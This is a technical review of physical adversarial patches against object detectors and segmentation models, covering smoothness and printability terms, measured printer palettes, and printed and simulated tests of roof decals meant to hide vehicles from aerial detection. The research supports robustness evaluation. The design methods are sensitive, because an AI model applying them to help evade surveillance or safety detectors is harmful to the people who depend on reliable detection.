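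Total variation is only a rough substitute for such a limit, because it can penalize useful structure more than useless noise. On a patch of 256 by 256 texels, black and white stripes 8 texels wide, which the camera could just about resolve, have a total variation of 7,936. A single-texel checkerboard with 5% contrast, which the camera would average away, has a total variation of only 6,528.

The band limit also depends on the view. In the simulated images, one pixel covered between 0.028 and 0.254 metres of ground, so $\rho$ ranged from 3.6 to 32.5. At 0.254 metres per pixel, the whole decal is about eight pixels wide, and a pattern designed for 0.056 metres per pixel would lose most of its detail.

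Wu and colleagues optimised patches for some detectors on images whose shorter side was 250 pixels, then tested them at 800 pixels, because training at the lower resolution produced stronger attacks. A plausible explanation is that small training images force the optimiser to use coarse structure, which survives more changes of size.

### Keeping the edges of a design

An ordinary smoothness penalty discourages all edges, including those that make a logo recognisable. Shrestha and colleagues use anchored total variation, which relaxes the penalty wherever the reference design has an edge:

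$$L_{\text{flat}} = \mathbb{E}_u\Big[\|\nabla p(u)\|\,\exp\!\big(-\|\nabla r(u)\|/\kappa\big)\Big]$$

Here $\nabla p(u)$ is the change in colour around position $u$ in the patch, $\nabla r(u)$ is the change at the same position in the reference, and $\kappa$ is 0.10. Where the reference is flat, the exponential equals 1 and the full penalty applies. The exponential falls to 0.37 where the reference changes by 0.1, and to 0.007 where it changes by 0.5. Lettering can therefore keep its sharp outlines while the penalty smooths the areas between them.

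The weight depends only on the reference, so the optimiser can also exaggerate the contrast along these outlines with almost no increase in the penalty. Preventing this requires a separate limit on colour, such as the hinged distance that Shrestha and colleagues use.

Their full-length test of how the constraints affect the attack compares only patches with all of the constraints and patches with none, so the effect of anchored total variation alone is unclear. In a short run of 400 optimisation steps, the attack worked best with only the band limit and anchored total variation. That advantage did not appear after 3,000 steps, so smoothing may have made the early search easier without improving the final patch.

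*Powerful Physical Adversarial Examples Against Practical Face Recognition Systems* (2022) relaxes the penalty in another way. It penalises a difference between two neighbouring pixels only if both have changed from their original values by more than a set threshold. This limits the penalty to large changes, which people are more likely to see.

### Optimising clusters of pixels

A penalty discourages isolated pixels but still allows them. The cluster method, published in November 2025, instead makes groups of pixels share one colour. It uses SLIC, an image-segmentation algorithm that assigns each pixel to the nearest cluster based on its two coordinates and three colour values. Every pixel then takes its cluster's average colour. The resulting irregular blocks of colour lose less detail than single pixels do when the patch is resized.

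Earlier work clustered the pixels once, before optimisation. The new method repeats the clustering with SLIC at every step and passes the gradient back through it. Each pixel receives the average gradient of its cluster. If the four pixels in a cluster have gradients of 4, 0, 0 and 0, each receives 1, so the optimiser can't change one pixel just because that pixel helps the attack. The clusters can still change shape, because pixels near a boundary can join another cluster at the next step.

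The researchers optimised patches against YOLOv2 and measured average precision for people, where a lower figure means a stronger attack. They treated the detector's own predictions on the unpatched images as correct, so average precision starts at 100%. The table includes two of the seven detectors they used to test transfer.

| Patch | YOLOv2 (white-box) | YOLOv5s (transfer) | Faster R-CNN (transfer) |
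|---|---|---|---|
| Random noise | 92.23% | 93.75% | 94.54% |
| Method of Thys and colleagues | 24.97% | 33.25% | 72.55% |
| 4,000 clusters | 22.23% | 37.73% | 68.86% |
| 3,600 clusters | 16.28% | 44.20% | 71.11% |

Both clustered patches beat the older design on YOLOv2 and on six of the seven transfer models, with YOLOv5s the exception. Several of the differences are small, and the two patches come from a large sweep of settings, so selection may account for part of the advantage. Clustering a patch only after its optimisation gave 30.64%, which suggests that clustering has to be part of the optimisation from the start. Attacks with fewer than about 1,000 clusters were weak, and using more than that brought no further gain.

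For the physical test, the researchers displayed the patches on a flat screen in front of life-sized cardboard figures and filmed them from 2 to 9 metres away. The clustered patches lowered the detector's scores more than the older design did at most distances and angles. However, all the optimised patches tended to weaken as the camera moved back, and the results fluctuated widely. When real people carried the patches, the clustered and older designs both failed under most changes of position and rotation. Because the patches were shown on a screen, the test supports the claim about changes of size but not any claim about printed patches.

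Zooming the pattern is a much simpler way to coarsen it. *Simultaneously Optimizing Perturbations and Positions for Black-box Adversarial Patch Attacks* (2022) used this on face patches before printing them on photo paper, and found total variation less effective.

### Generating a patch with an untrained network

*Robust Synthesis of Adversarial Visual Examples Using a Deep Image Prior* (Gittings, Schneider and Collomosse, 2019) replaces the penalty with a convolutional network. The network starts with random weights and turns a fixed grid of noise into the patch. The optimiser changes the network's weights instead of the patch's pixels. Because the network applies the same small filters across the whole image, it learns repeated, natural-looking texture faster than irregular noise, a tendency called the deep image prior. This only delays the noise, so a long optimisation could still produce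 it.

Gittings and colleagues optimised universal patches on 999 ImageNet photographs and placed them at random positions in new images. Averaged over ten target classes, the patches performed about as well as those of Brown and colleagues. They also outperformed an ordinary photograph of the target object pasted into the image, so their effect did not come only from covering part of the scene.

Gittings and colleagues found the method's advantage in robustness in a different experiment, where they slightly altered whole images. After rotations of up to half a degree, 45% of these images still fooled VGG-19, compared with 5% for the Carlini–Wagner attack. After JPEG compression, the figures were 63% and 7%. Patches already allow much larger pixel changes, so they may gain less from the network.

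### Changing only the smoothness term

Few studies vary only the smoothness penalty. Zhu and colleagues did so for a patch optimised on YOLOv5 and Faster R-CNN, and measured mean average precision on COCO images.

| Detector | With total variation | Without |
|---|---|---|
| YOLOv5 (white-box) | 23.61% | 25.04% |
| Faster R-CNN (white-box) | 29.27% | 37.81% |
| SSD (transfer) | 32.08% | 31.87% |

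The penalty made the attack clearly stronger on Faster R-CNN and had little effect on the other two detectors. As with the extra penalties tested by Kazoom and colleagues, the gain must come from an easier search or from better results on new images. The 300-pixel patch also has to shrink to fit most objects in a 416-pixel image, which removes fine detail even without printing. Zhu and colleagues say that patches without the penalty are less robust in the physical world, but this comparison was digital.

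*CBA* (2023) tested the smoothness penalty on 18 aircraft in a scaled-down physical scene, measuring the attack on the SSD detector at weights of 0, 0.15, 1.5, 15 and 150. With little or no smoothing, the patch lost strength when moved from the digital design to the physical scene. Very strong smoothing made the pattern too simple to attack well. *CBA* chose a weight of 1.5, but with only 18 aircraft, each additional miss changes the success rate by 5.6 percentage points.

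Woo and Lee (2026), in *Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection*, also favoured moderate smoothing in their aerial tests. Smoothness weights of 1.0 and 2.5 produced patches that looked less unnatural and remained effective, and they preferred 2.5. They kept the printability weight fixed, so they could not tell how the two terms interact.

In the cluster study, by contrast, patches optimised with a smoothness weight of 2.5 performed about the same in digital tests as those with no penalty. The clusters had already removed single-pixel noise, so there was little left for the penalty to smooth.

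These results are consistent with the band limit. Smoothing helps when the patch is distant or shrunk in the model's input, because it moves the attack into structure that survives the loss of resolution. If every texel fills at least one image pixel, the camera can record much more detail, and the penalty may only remove patterns the attack could have used.

### Smooth patches can still stand out

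A patch can have low total variation and still have garish colours or a strange shape. A patch of 256 by 256 pixels that is half violet and half yellow has only one boundary, so it scores less than 1% of what random noise scores, but it would still stand out on a grey coat. Wu and colleagues' strongest patch against YOLOv2 had a smoothness penalty and looked like part of a Seurat painting, with people and umbrellas.

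Guesmi and colleagues' tests of DAP separate the effect of smoothness from that of resemblance to a harmless picture. Colour changes in the patch became sharper when they removed the total variation (smoothness) term. When they removed the similarity term, the patch turned to noise even with the smoothness term in place, so the weight on smoothness was evidently too low to prevent noise by itself.

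A higher weight would not solve the problem, because the penalty compares the patch's pixels only with each other, not with the scene. A plain grey square has a total variation of zero, but its smoothness would make it visible on a hedge or a gravel path.

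## Printability and what happens when a patch is printed

A smooth patch can still contain colours that no printer can produce. A screen emits red, green and blue light, while a printer lays ink on a surface that reflects light. The range of colours that a printer can produce on a given material is its gamut, and an optimiser can choose many values outside it. The printing software replaces each of these with a colour at the edge of the gamut. Two different bright greens may then print as the same duller green, which removes any pattern that depended on the contrast between them.

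### The non-printability score

The usual remedy dates from 2016, when Sharif and colleagues introduced the non-printability score in their work on printed eyeglass frames. The score compares each pixel's colour $p$ with a list $C$ of printable colours and multiplies the distances:

$$\text{NPS}_{\text{product}}(p) = \prod_{c \in C} |p - c|$$

Each pixel's score is the product of its distances to every colour on a list of printable colours, and the patch's score is the sum over its pixels. If a pixel matches any colour on the list, one of the distances is zero, so the pixel's score is zero.

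Thys and colleagues credit the score to Sharif and colleagues but use a simpler form, which keeps only the distance to the nearest printable colour:

$$\text{NPS}_{\text{nearest}}(p) = \min_{c \in C} |p - c|$$

Liu and colleagues, in their work on ship detection, square this distance, as does *A Unified Evaluation Framework of Physical Adversarial Robustness*.

Suppose the list contains only a dull red (0.75, 0.15, 0.15) and a mid-grey (0.5, 0.5, 0.5), with colour values from 0 to 1. The table gives the scores for a bright red pixel (0.95, 0.05, 0.05) and a pixel whose colour is halfway between the two printable ones.

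| Pixel | Distance to dull red | Distance to grey | Nearest | Nearest, squared | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bright red | 0.245 | 0.779 | 0.245 | 0.060 | 0.191 |
| Halfway colour | 0.277 | 0.277 | 0.277 | 0.077 | 0.077 |

The nearest-colour form rates the halfway colour as slightly less printable than the bright red, but the product form rates it as much more printable. During optimisation, the nearest-colour form pulls the bright red pixel only towards the dull red, while the product form pulls it towards both printable colours, about three times as strongly towards the dull red as towards the grey.

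Squaring the distance to the nearest printable colour weakens the penalty's pull as a pixel approaches that colour. If the attack benefits from a slightly different colour, the optimiser will settle close to the printable one but not exactly on it. Without the square, the pull stays constant, so a large enough weight can bring the pixel exactly to the printable colour.

The product depends heavily on the length of the list. With 30 colours, each at a distance of 0.7, the product is about 0.00002. If each distance were 1.1, it would be about 17. A weight that suits one list may therefore be far too weak or too strong for another, so the nearest-colour form is easier to use.

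### Why a low score does not guarantee a printable patch

A list of printable colours describes a gamut only roughly. A printer that can produce the dull red and the grey can almost certainly produce the colour halfway between them, yet all three forms of the score penalise that colour. A longer list reduces this problem but takes more computation.

The list also has to come from the printer that will print the patch. Sharif and colleagues printed a palette, photographed it and reduced the result to 30 colours. Many later papers report no measurement of their own. Thys and colleagues, for example, describe the score only as a measure of how well a common printer can represent the patch. A list from one printer may include colours that another can't print, and the same printer may produce different colours on cotton than on glossy paper.

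All three forms of the score measure distance in red, green and blue values. CIEDE2000 would better predict whether a printed logo will look right, but it isn't clear that it would better predict whether the attack will still work, because the victim model also receives red, green and blue values.

The most serious weakness is that the score is a penalty, and researchers often give it very little weight. *A Unified Evaluation Framework of Physical Adversarial Robustness* averages the squared distance over all pixels and multiplies the average by 0.01. With the two-colour list above, an entirely bright red, unprintable patch would add only 0.0006 to the loss. For an ordinary detector, its attack loss is the highest confidence assigned to a person, so the optimiser would keep the bright red if it lowered that confidence by as little as 0.001.

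Averaging can also hide the colours that matter most. If the attack depends on a few saturated spots in a mostly grey patch, the score will be low even though printing would change those spots.

### Measuring the gamut of one printer

Shrestha and colleagues measured printed colours instead of using the generic list. They printed a chart of 216 colours with the printer and material they planned to use for their roof decals, scanned it, and compared each scanned colour with the one they had requested.

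The median difference was 14.4 CIEDE2000 units, and 5% of the colours were off by about 25 units or more. Most of these errors would be obvious to the eye. The colours also became much duller, with mean chroma falling 46%, from 60.1 to 32.7.

These figures describe one printer and one material. They also include any scanner error, and a scanner's even light differs from sunlight on a vehicle roof. The chart still matches the real printing process much more closely than a generic list does.

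Shrestha and colleagues then reduced the measured colours to a palette of eight, which they call inks. Each ink is a finished colour that the printer may mix from several cartridges. A hard constraint moves every patch colour to an ink in the palette. The palette also includes the colours of the harmless reference design, so that the patch can still resemble it.

A hard palette makes the search more difficult because a small change to a colour usually leaves it nearest to the same ink, so the true gradient of this step is zero almost everywhere. The program therefore calculates the gradient as if the colour had not moved. It also adds a penalty on the CIEDE2000 distance to the inks, which blends the nearest candidates instead of switching abruptly between them. The blending is slight, since an ink one unit further away than the nearest has less than 2% of the nearest ink's influence on the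 gradient.

Shrestha and colleagues also tried giving each region of the patch a separate adjustable score for every ink. On four fixed frames, the patch then removed 28.2% of the vehicle pixels outside its own area, up from 19.5%. The method did not improve results on new frames for a patch meant to work on many vehicles.

For one segmentation model, UPerNet-Swin-T, the change may have mattered more. The original search failed, producing a patch with a success rate of 0.005, against 0.003 for an unoptimised decal. Net attack success rose to 0.056 after the researchers changed the treatment of inks and the attack loss together, so the ink scores may not explain the improvement. The case does show that a weak result under a hard palette can come from a failed search, even when the palette permits a stronger attack.

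### Comparing two palettes in simulation

Shrestha and colleagues optimised two versions of a roof decal to find out how the measured gamut affects the attack. One used the measured palette, and the other used evenly spaced colours from the full red, green and blue range, which they call the colour cube. The two versions shared all 17 recorded settings apart from the palette, including a width of 2 metres, 3,000 optimisation steps and the same reference design.

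The images came from a simulated city with ten target vehicles. The researchers optimised the decals on 855 views of seven vehicles, nearly all from directly above, and tested them on 2,534 views of the other three, a box truck and two pickups. The test views covered altitudes of 19 to 63 metres and angles of up to 70 degrees from vertical.

The researchers tested the decals on eleven victim models: six segmentation models with a fixed set of classes, four object detectors, and CLIPSeg, an open-vocabulary model that segments whatever a text prompt describes. They optimised the decals with gradients from the segmentation model SegFormer-B0 and the detector RetinaNet, so the results for the other nine models measure transfer.

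The optimisation was run with three random seeds for each palette. The table gives the mean attack success rate over the three runs and the rate for the unoptimised reference design at the same size.

| Victim model | Control | Colour cube | Measured gamut | Change | Do the ranges overlap? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepLabv3-R101 | 0.173 | 0.655 | 0.775 | +0.120 | No |
| SegFormer-B0 | 0.001 | 0.106 | 0.147 | +0.041 | No |
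| SegFormer-B2 | 0.000 | 0.012 | 0.017 | +0.005 | No |
| FCN-R50 | 0.012 | 0.187 | 0.213 | +0.025 | Yes |
| UPerNet-ConvNeXt-T | 0.010 | 0.050 | 0.060 | +0.010 | Yes |
| UPerNet-Swin-T | 0.003 | 0.037 | 0.035 | -0.003 | Yes |
| CLIPSeg, "a car" | 0.326 | 0.553 | 0.434 | -0.120 | No |
| CLIPSeg, "a parked car" | 0.370 | 0.536 | 0.414 | -0.122 | No |
| RetinaNet | 0.034 | 0.054 | 0.051 | -0.002 | Yes |
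| Faster R-CNN | 0.011 | 0.034 | 0.027 | -0.007 | Barely separate |
| FCOS | 0.049 | 0.066 | 0.056 | -0.010 | No |
| YOLOv8n | 0.037 | 0.062 | 0.044 | -0.018 | No |

The measured gamut raised the success rate on three of the six fixed-class segmentation models and lowered it on CLIPSeg and on two of the four detectors. The other differences are too small or too variable to interpret. Repeating the runs was important because, in the first pair of patches, the measured gamut had done better on all six fixed-class models.

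Three runs per palette is a small sample. If the palettes made no difference, the two sets of three results would separate completely about one time in ten. That would produce about one separation by chance across the table's 12 rows, and the table has seven clear ones. But the rows are not independent, because the same six patches produced all of them, so one unusually good or bad patch could affect several rows.

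The size of the effect also varies widely. On SegFormer-B2, the gain of 0.005 amounts to about 11 more failures in some 2,200 views. The largest gain is on DeepLabv3-R101, which found the vehicle in only 27% of the test views before the researchers added a decal, so the high success rates against it apply only to those views. On the detectors, much of each success rate comes from putting any decal on the vehicle, so the comparison between palettes concerns only the small remainder.

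The experiment compares two fixed lists of colours, neither of which contains the other, so the gains do not contradict the expectation that a smaller range of colours might weaken every attack. The experiment does not show that a patch limited to printable colours can beat one that may use any colour.

The simulation also favours the colour-cube patch because it scores the patch in the colours the optimiser chose, which are a median of 8.0 CIEDE2000 units from the nearest colour the printer can produce. The median distance for the measured-gamut patch is zero. Printing would change the colour-cube patch more, so its advantage on CLIPSeg and the detectors might shrink or vanish.

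### Which property of the palette matters

Duller or fewer colours may explain the gains by keeping the optimiser from relying on fragile details. Shrestha and colleagues tested this with 11 more patches on SegFormer-B0, varying the palette's chroma, number of inks or hues while keeping all other settings fixed.

| Palette | Inks | Mean chroma | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half the measured chroma | 8 | 16.4 | 0.103 |
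| Measured gamut | 8 | 32.8 | 0.151 |
| Higher chroma | 8 | 47.7 | 0.146 |
| Highest chroma | 8 | 58.6 | 0.142 |
| Three inks | 3 | 31.9 | 0.110 |
| Five inks | 5 | 31.7 | 0.119 |
| Sixteen inks | 16 | 34.0 | 0.107 |
| Thirty-two inks | 32 | 33.7 | 0.126 |
| Random hues A | 8 | 30.2 | 0.035 |
| Random hues B | 8 | 32.8 | 0.113 |
| Random hues C | 8 | 27.5 | 0.136 |

The chroma results are fairly convincing evidence that dullness does not explain the measured gamut's advantage. When the researchers made the same hues more vivid, up to and beyond the colour cube's mean chroma of 54.6, the success rate barely changed and stayed above those of all three colour cube runs (0.098 to 0.118). Very dull colours even seem to weaken the attack.

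The success rate shows no trend with the number of inks either, but this evidence is weaker. A palette of 16 inks contains different hues from a palette of eight, and hues can make a large difference. The random palettes, which had the same number of inks and the same intended lightness and chroma as the measured one, had success rates from 0.035 to 0.136. The standard deviation of these rates was about three times that of repeated runs with a single palette. Variation this large could hide a moderate effect of the number of inks.

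Shrestha and colleagues conclude that the particular colours matter more than their number or vividness. They leave open why the measured colours suit some models. The measured palette did better than the three random ones, but this could well be chance, since any one of four equally good palettes has a one-in-four chance of coming first. They also optimised each palette only once and tested a single model. They suggest trying many more random palettes, with several runs of each, to find out whether the measured gamut is unusual or just did well by chance.

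The choice of random palette can change the success rate almost fourfold, so a defender can't rely on a single test. If one printable patch performs poorly, that is little evidence of how the model would handle another.

### Testing the decals in print

Shrestha and colleagues printed the measured-gamut decal at a small scale and attached it to two die-cast model vehicles. With the same lens, a one-fiftieth scale model seen from 1 metre fills as much of the picture as a real vehicle seen from 50 metres. They took 24 pairs of photographs under three kinds of lighting, each pair showing a vehicle with and without the decal from the same position.

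In 21 pairs, the simulated altitude fell within the range that the researchers had tested on the computer. RetinaNet found the bare vehicle in all 21 and still found it after they added the decal. With no successes in 21 attempts, the upper limit of a one-sided 95% confidence interval is

$$p_{\max} = 1 - 0.05^{1/21} = 0.133$$

In simulation, the corresponding success rate for views from nearly overhead was 0.121. If the true rate for the printed test were the same and the photographs were independent, there would be about a 7% chance of seeing no successes. The printed result is therefore compatible with that rate as well as with a complete failure to transfer.

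The upper limit of 0.133 is probably too low, because it is based on treating the 21 pairs of photographs as independent when they came from only seven camera positions. Counting each position as one observation would raise the limit to about 0.35. The study does use the seven positions when it analyses changes in the detector's confidence.

The confidence scores also show little effect from the decal. It lowered the detector's score by 0.024 on average, but one position accounted for nearly all of this. Without that position, the average reduction was 0.003.

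The other three pairs came from closer range, equivalent to altitudes below those in the simulation. RetinaNet found the bare vehicle in two of them, and in one of these the decal worked, reducing the vehicle's score from 0.570 to 0.356. Shrestha and colleagues excluded these pairs because of the distance but still report the success. This result fits the simulation results, where the attack on SegFormer-B0 was much stronger from low altitude, but one case is not enough to estimate a success rate.

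The printed test had little chance of showing whether the measured gamut helps. The researchers did not print the colour-cube version for comparison. The clearest gains in simulation were on segmentation models, which they could not test in print because SegFormer-B0 outlined the bare model vehicle well enough in only 5 of the 24 photographs. The remaining test used RetinaNet, on which the two palettes had performed almost equally in simulation.

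Shrestha and colleagues also took their photographs only indoors and on a driveway, from almost directly overhead, and put the decal on a pickup's cargo bed instead of the roof it was optimised for. Small model vehicles don't reproduce the paint, dust and glare of a full-sized vehicle outdoors. The team makes no claim about real vehicles and estimates that a conclusive test would need around 100 usable pairs.

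### A printed failure with no printability term

Printed patches had already failed in a more realistic test in the Californian desert. For *Empirical Evaluation of Physical Adversarial Patch Attacks Against Overhead Object Detection Models* (2022), Hartnett, Zhang and colleagues put printed patches on the roof of a Jeep and on the ground along its route. A drone filmed the vehicle in 22 video sequences, mostly from about 120 metres. The team used four versions of the Faster R-CNN detector and printed patches in several sizes on office paper, matte paper and fabric.

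The patches were meant to create false detections and draw the detector away from real objects, but they did neither on the Jeep. The researchers found no frame of drone footage in which a patch worked as intended.

The same attack had been strong in image files before the patches were printed, and the optimised patterns lowered detection accuracy much more than random ones. On one version of the detector, which the team had trained further on aerial photographs of cars, mean average precision fell from 0.45 to 0.27 with a large random patch and to 0.00 with an optimised patch of the same size. On another, trained on drone images of military vehicles, a random patch had no effect and the optimised one reduced mean average precision from 0.71 to 0.02.

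The attack as Hartnett and colleagues describe it has no printability term and only keeps pixel values within the range that an image file allows. Even so, the printed colours were evidently good enough for at least part of the attack to work. When the team photographed the printed patches from close up with a phone, the detector reported many objects that were not there, while it reported none in a photograph of a white wall. This suggests that something other than unprintable colours caused the failure.

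Hartnett and colleagues suspect that size was the main problem. One patch was 160 pixels wide and designed for satellite images in which each pixel covers 30 centimetres of ground. At that scale the patch would be 48 metres wide, about 40 times the width of the largest print. In a digital demonstration, shrinking a patch to 89.5% of its original size removed its effect. They had optimised only one of their patches over random changes of size, and the optimisation did not help.

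Some limits of the study make its failure less general. The team judged the drone footage partly by eye, and the detectors had not been trained on images of that site. The close-up photographs had no printed control, such as a sheet of random noise, so any colourful square might have caused some of the false detections. The study is still useful for judging printability terms, because it suggests that accurate colours would not have made these patches work when the drone's camera recorded them at the wrong scale.

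### Printed patches that worked from the air

In *Physical Adversarial Attacks on an Aerial Imagery Object Detector*, Du, Chen and colleagues (2021) placed printed patches on and near cars, took images of them from the air and tested the images on a car detector. They accounted for lighting, weather and seasons, and concluded that such attacks are a realistic threat.

Woo and Lee report detailed results for printed patches in a similar setting, but the caption of their printed-patch table cites Du and colleagues, so the numbers may not come from a separate experiment. Until that is clear, the two papers are best counted as one body of evidence.

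The images show grey, white and blue cars on a side street, from a height of about 40 metres, and in a car park, from a drone at about 60 metres. One patch design was a 119 by 84 centimetre sheet of coated paper on the car's roof. The other was a set of strips 3.2 metres long and 20 centimetres wide on the ground around the car. The measure is the ratio of the detector's average objectness score with the patch to its average score without it, so a lower ratio means a stronger attack.

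On the side street, the roof patch produced ratios between 0.197 and 0.343, and the strips produced ratios of 0.429 and 0.748. In the car park, the roof patch worked better in shade, with a ratio of 0.208, than in direct sun, with ratios of 0.509 and 0.746.

A car can lose much of its objectness score and still exceed the detector's threshold, so the ratio is not a success rate. There was no printed control, but the digital tests provide a rough substitute. In those tests, a random roof patch reduced objectness by 29%, a ratio of about 0.71. Most of the printed roof patches had far lower ratios, so their pattern probably mattered. But the ratio of 0.746 in the car park was no better than that of the random patch in the digital tests.

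Printing also reversed which of the two designs worked better. In image files, the best strips reduced objectness by 85.5% and the best roof patch by 72.6%. Woo and Lee attribute the reversal to the difficulty of keeping strips aligned with the car, while a roof patch moves with it. The strips may also be too narrow. If each image pixel covered 5.6 centimetres, as in the main setting of the decal study, a strip would be less than four pixels wide and most of its detail would be lost in the camera image.

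None of these results isolate the effect of the printability term, because Woo and Lee kept its weight fixed. The poor results in sunlight may be partly due to glare, which the term does not measure. A sheet of coated paper can have the right colours under a scanner and still reflect the sun into the camera. Glare is only one possible explanation, since the cars and their surroundings also varied.

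The printed roof patches were similar in size in both tests, at 122 centimetres square in the desert and 119 by 84 centimetres here. But the desert drone flew two to three times higher, and most of the desert patches were prepared for only one scale, whereas Woo and Lee describe optimising over random sizes and rotations. Distance and preparation could explain why one set of prints worked and the other did not, without any difference in colour.

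### Printable patches that nobody printed

Many papers include a printability term but test their patches only as image files. *A Unified Evaluation Framework of Physical Adversarial Robustness*, for example, compares six detectors with five compact vision-language models, which find an object described in words and can run on small devices. Its patches caused failures in 9.2% to 78.3% of the cases that each model had handled correctly with a plain grey patch in place. "Physical" in the title refers to the kind of attack, and the paper acknowledges that no patches were printed.

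The grey patch is a good control for the effect of covering part of a person, but it doesn't test printability, because the printability and smoothness weights stayed at 0.01 throughout. The patches for detectors still contained high-frequency patterns, which suggests that such small weights had little effect on the optimisation.

Liu and colleagues also compared their optimised patch with a random one, but only in a digital test. Against the ship detector YOLOv5-N, the optimised patch had a success rate of 58.0%, compared with 7.6% for the random patch. They never removed the printability term, so the result does not show how much the term weakened the attack, and a digital test can't show how much it would have helped a printed patch.

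Thys and colleagues printed their patch at about 40 centimetres square and filmed people holding it. They say it generally worked quite well when held in the right position, but they give no success rate for the printed version. They compared the patch with random noise digitally, as did Hartnett and colleagues and Woo and Lee with theirs.

### How to test the term itself

A direct test would print two patches that differ only in whether their optimisation included the printability term, and photograph them in the same places and light, along with an unoptimised design of the same size. Both patches would also need testing digitally, because the term could make a patch weaker on the computer but stronger on paper, and only the change between the two would show whether the term had worked.

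Shrestha and colleagues' colour-cube and measured-gamut decals are already a suitable pair, and printing both would show whether measuring a printer is worth the effort. If the decals succeeded as often in print as in simulation, detecting the difference between them on DeepLabv3-R101 with 80% probability would take about 220 independent photographs of each. On SegFormer-B0, where the difference is smaller, it would take about 1,000.

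## How the constraints change attack strength

Constraining a patch's appearance removes patterns the attack could otherwise use, so the best constrained patch cannot reach a lower loss on the training images than the best unconstrained one. *Diff-NAT* (Yan, Zou and colleagues, 2026) attributes the limited strength of earlier natural-looking patches to this narrower search. However, this limit does not determine how well an actual patch works on new images, on other models or in print.

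### Why a smaller set cannot contain a better patch

Let $P$ be the set of all patches, $S$ the patches that a hard constraint permits, and $L(p)$ the attack loss of patch $p$, which is low when the attack works. Every patch in $S$ is also in $P$, so

$$\min_{p \in S} L(p) \;\ge\; \min_{p \in P} L(p)$$

Adding another constraint shrinks $S$, and the lowest loss either stays the same or rises.

A similar result holds for penalties. Let $R(p)$ be the appearance loss, and let $p_1$ and $p_2$ be the best patches at weights $w_1$ and $w_2$, where $w_2$ is larger. Each patch is the best at its own weight, so

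$$L(p_1)+w_1R(p_1) \le L(p_2)+w_1R(p_2), \qquad L(p_2)+w_2R(p_2) \le L(p_1)+w_2R(p_1)$$

Adding the two inequalities gives $R(p_2) \le R(p_1)$, so the larger weight produces a patch at least as close to the wanted appearance. Substituting this into the first inequality gives $L(p_2) \ge L(p_1)$, so the attack loss is at least as high. AdvCam's success rates fit this pattern because they rose as the weight on the attack increased.

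### What the argument leaves open

The argument applies only when one permitted set contains the other. It doesn't establish whether a rust style allows stronger attacks than a reference picture of a dog, or how the measured inks in the decal study compare with the colour cube.

It also assumes that the optimiser finds the best patch in each set, which is unlikely with nearly 200,000 free values and a few thousand steps. A constraint that removes many poor patches can help a limited search find a better patch, even though the larger set contains an even better one. Imperfect searches may also explain why MVPatch did not weaken steadily as its similarity weight rose.

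Finally, a patch with a lower training loss can do worse under other conditions. *Aesthetic Yet Customizable Adversarial Patches Towards Physical Attacks*, by Wei, Yu and colleagues, presents ACAP, a method that trains a network to turn a cartoon into a patch that keeps the cartoon's content, takes on the style of an artwork and hides people from YOLOv2. The paper compares ACAP with the patch of Thys and colleagues, whose only constraints are smoothness and printability terms. At a fixed image size, the older patch was much stronger, cutting average precision (AP) to 25.53%, against 46.57% for ACAP. Resizing the images at random raised AP to 67.02% for the older patch but only to 50.75% for ACAP.

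ACAP was probably more robust because of its training rather than its style. Wei's team trained it on randomly resized images, from 320 to 608 pixels, and the older patch was not trained this way. The reversal still shows that which patch looks stronger can depend on the test conditions.

### From free pixels to a full set of constraints

Shrestha and colleagues compared unconstrained and constrained versions of their roof decal on the segmentation model SegFormer-B0. Both decals were 1.2 metres wide and were optimised with the same training images, number of steps and other settings. The unconstrained decal could use any pixel values, while the other had to satisfy the band limit, the smoothness term, the ink palette and the term for closeness to a reference design. Together, these constraints reduced the number of free values from 196,608 to 378. The attack success rate fell from 0.042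 to 0.001, or from about 76 failures to 2 in some 1,800 views.

Each rate comes from a single run. The unconstrained decal was also weak, so the test can't show how much the constraints would weaken a strong attack.

A second pair of decals, 2 metres wide, was stronger. In views from almost directly overhead, success fell from 0.555 without constraints to 0.223 with all of them. However, the constrained decal was trained for 6,000 optimisation steps instead of 3,000, and its number of free values rose to 1,386 alongside a change in another setting. The extra steps should have helped it, so it is credible that the constraints reduced success, but the size of the fall does not measure their effect alone.

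The constraints seem to weaken the attack more when the search is longer. After 1,000 steps, an unconstrained 2-metre patch had a success rate of 0.171 and a constrained one 0.147, measured on every fifth test view. After 3,000 steps, and on all the test views, an unconstrained patch reached 0.265, while three constrained patches ranged from 0.127 to 0.172. The unconstrained patch apparently gained more from the longer search, so a study with short training runs could make it look as if the constraints barely weaken the attack.

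Viewing height made an even larger difference. For the constrained decal seen from almost overhead, success fell from 0.691 at heights of 19 to 30 metres to 0.036 at 50 to 63 metres. Even if an attacker relaxed every constraint, the decal would still lose visible detail at greater heights.

### The cost of working on every vehicle

Shrestha and colleagues compared universal and fitted patches against SegFormer-B0 on 24 overhead views. The same views also help to separate the attack strength lost to the constraints from that lost to universality. The table gives the success rate, the mean fall in overlap between the predicted and true vehicle outlines, and the share of vehicle pixels lost beneath the decal. Overlap runs from 0 for no match to 1 for a perfect one.

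| Patch | Success rate | Fall in overlap | Vehicle pixels lost beneath decal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Universal, printable | 0.417 | 0.195 | 25.2% |
| Universal, free pixels | 0.583 | 0.296 | 34.1% |
| Fitted to one view, printable | 1.000 | 0.567 | 48.0% |
| Fitted to one view, free pixels | 1.000 | 0.755 | 48.4% |

Both kinds of fitted patch succeeded every time, so success rates do not show how much printability weakens the attack. Overlap fell by 0.755 with free-pixel patches and by 0.567 with printable ones, a difference of 0.188. Making the free-pixel patch universal instead of fitted reduced the fall by 0.459, more than twice that difference. Most of the fitted free-pixel patches' extra damage was outside the decal, where they removed about seven times as many vehicle pixels as the universal patch.

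A universal patch is weaker because one pattern has to lower the average loss over many views. A change that helps in one view may hurt in another, and the two effects partly cancel. Poor generalisation to new vehicles seems to be a smaller problem. One free universal patch removed only 3.3% of the pixels outside the decal even on its training views, compared with 2.2% on new ones.

The choice of attack loss does not explain the weakness either, since none of the four alternatives the team tried beat the original. When the loss counted only damage outside the decal, success on the test views fell from 0.147 to 0.019.

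The universal patches give a less certain estimate of how much the printability constraint weakens the attack. The success rate was 0.583 without the constraint and 0.417 with it, a difference of only four of the 24 views, and each view shows one of two pickups. The team also trained only the printable patch with simulated printing, which randomly varied the ink, surface and lighting, so this training may explain part of the difference. The same training could help the printable patch work as a real decal, while the unconstrained patch would lose colours that the printer can't reproduce.

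The fitted patches had no simulated printing either. Even the printable ones beat the unconstrained universal patch, but their constraints may still have weakened them.

### How much success comes from any object

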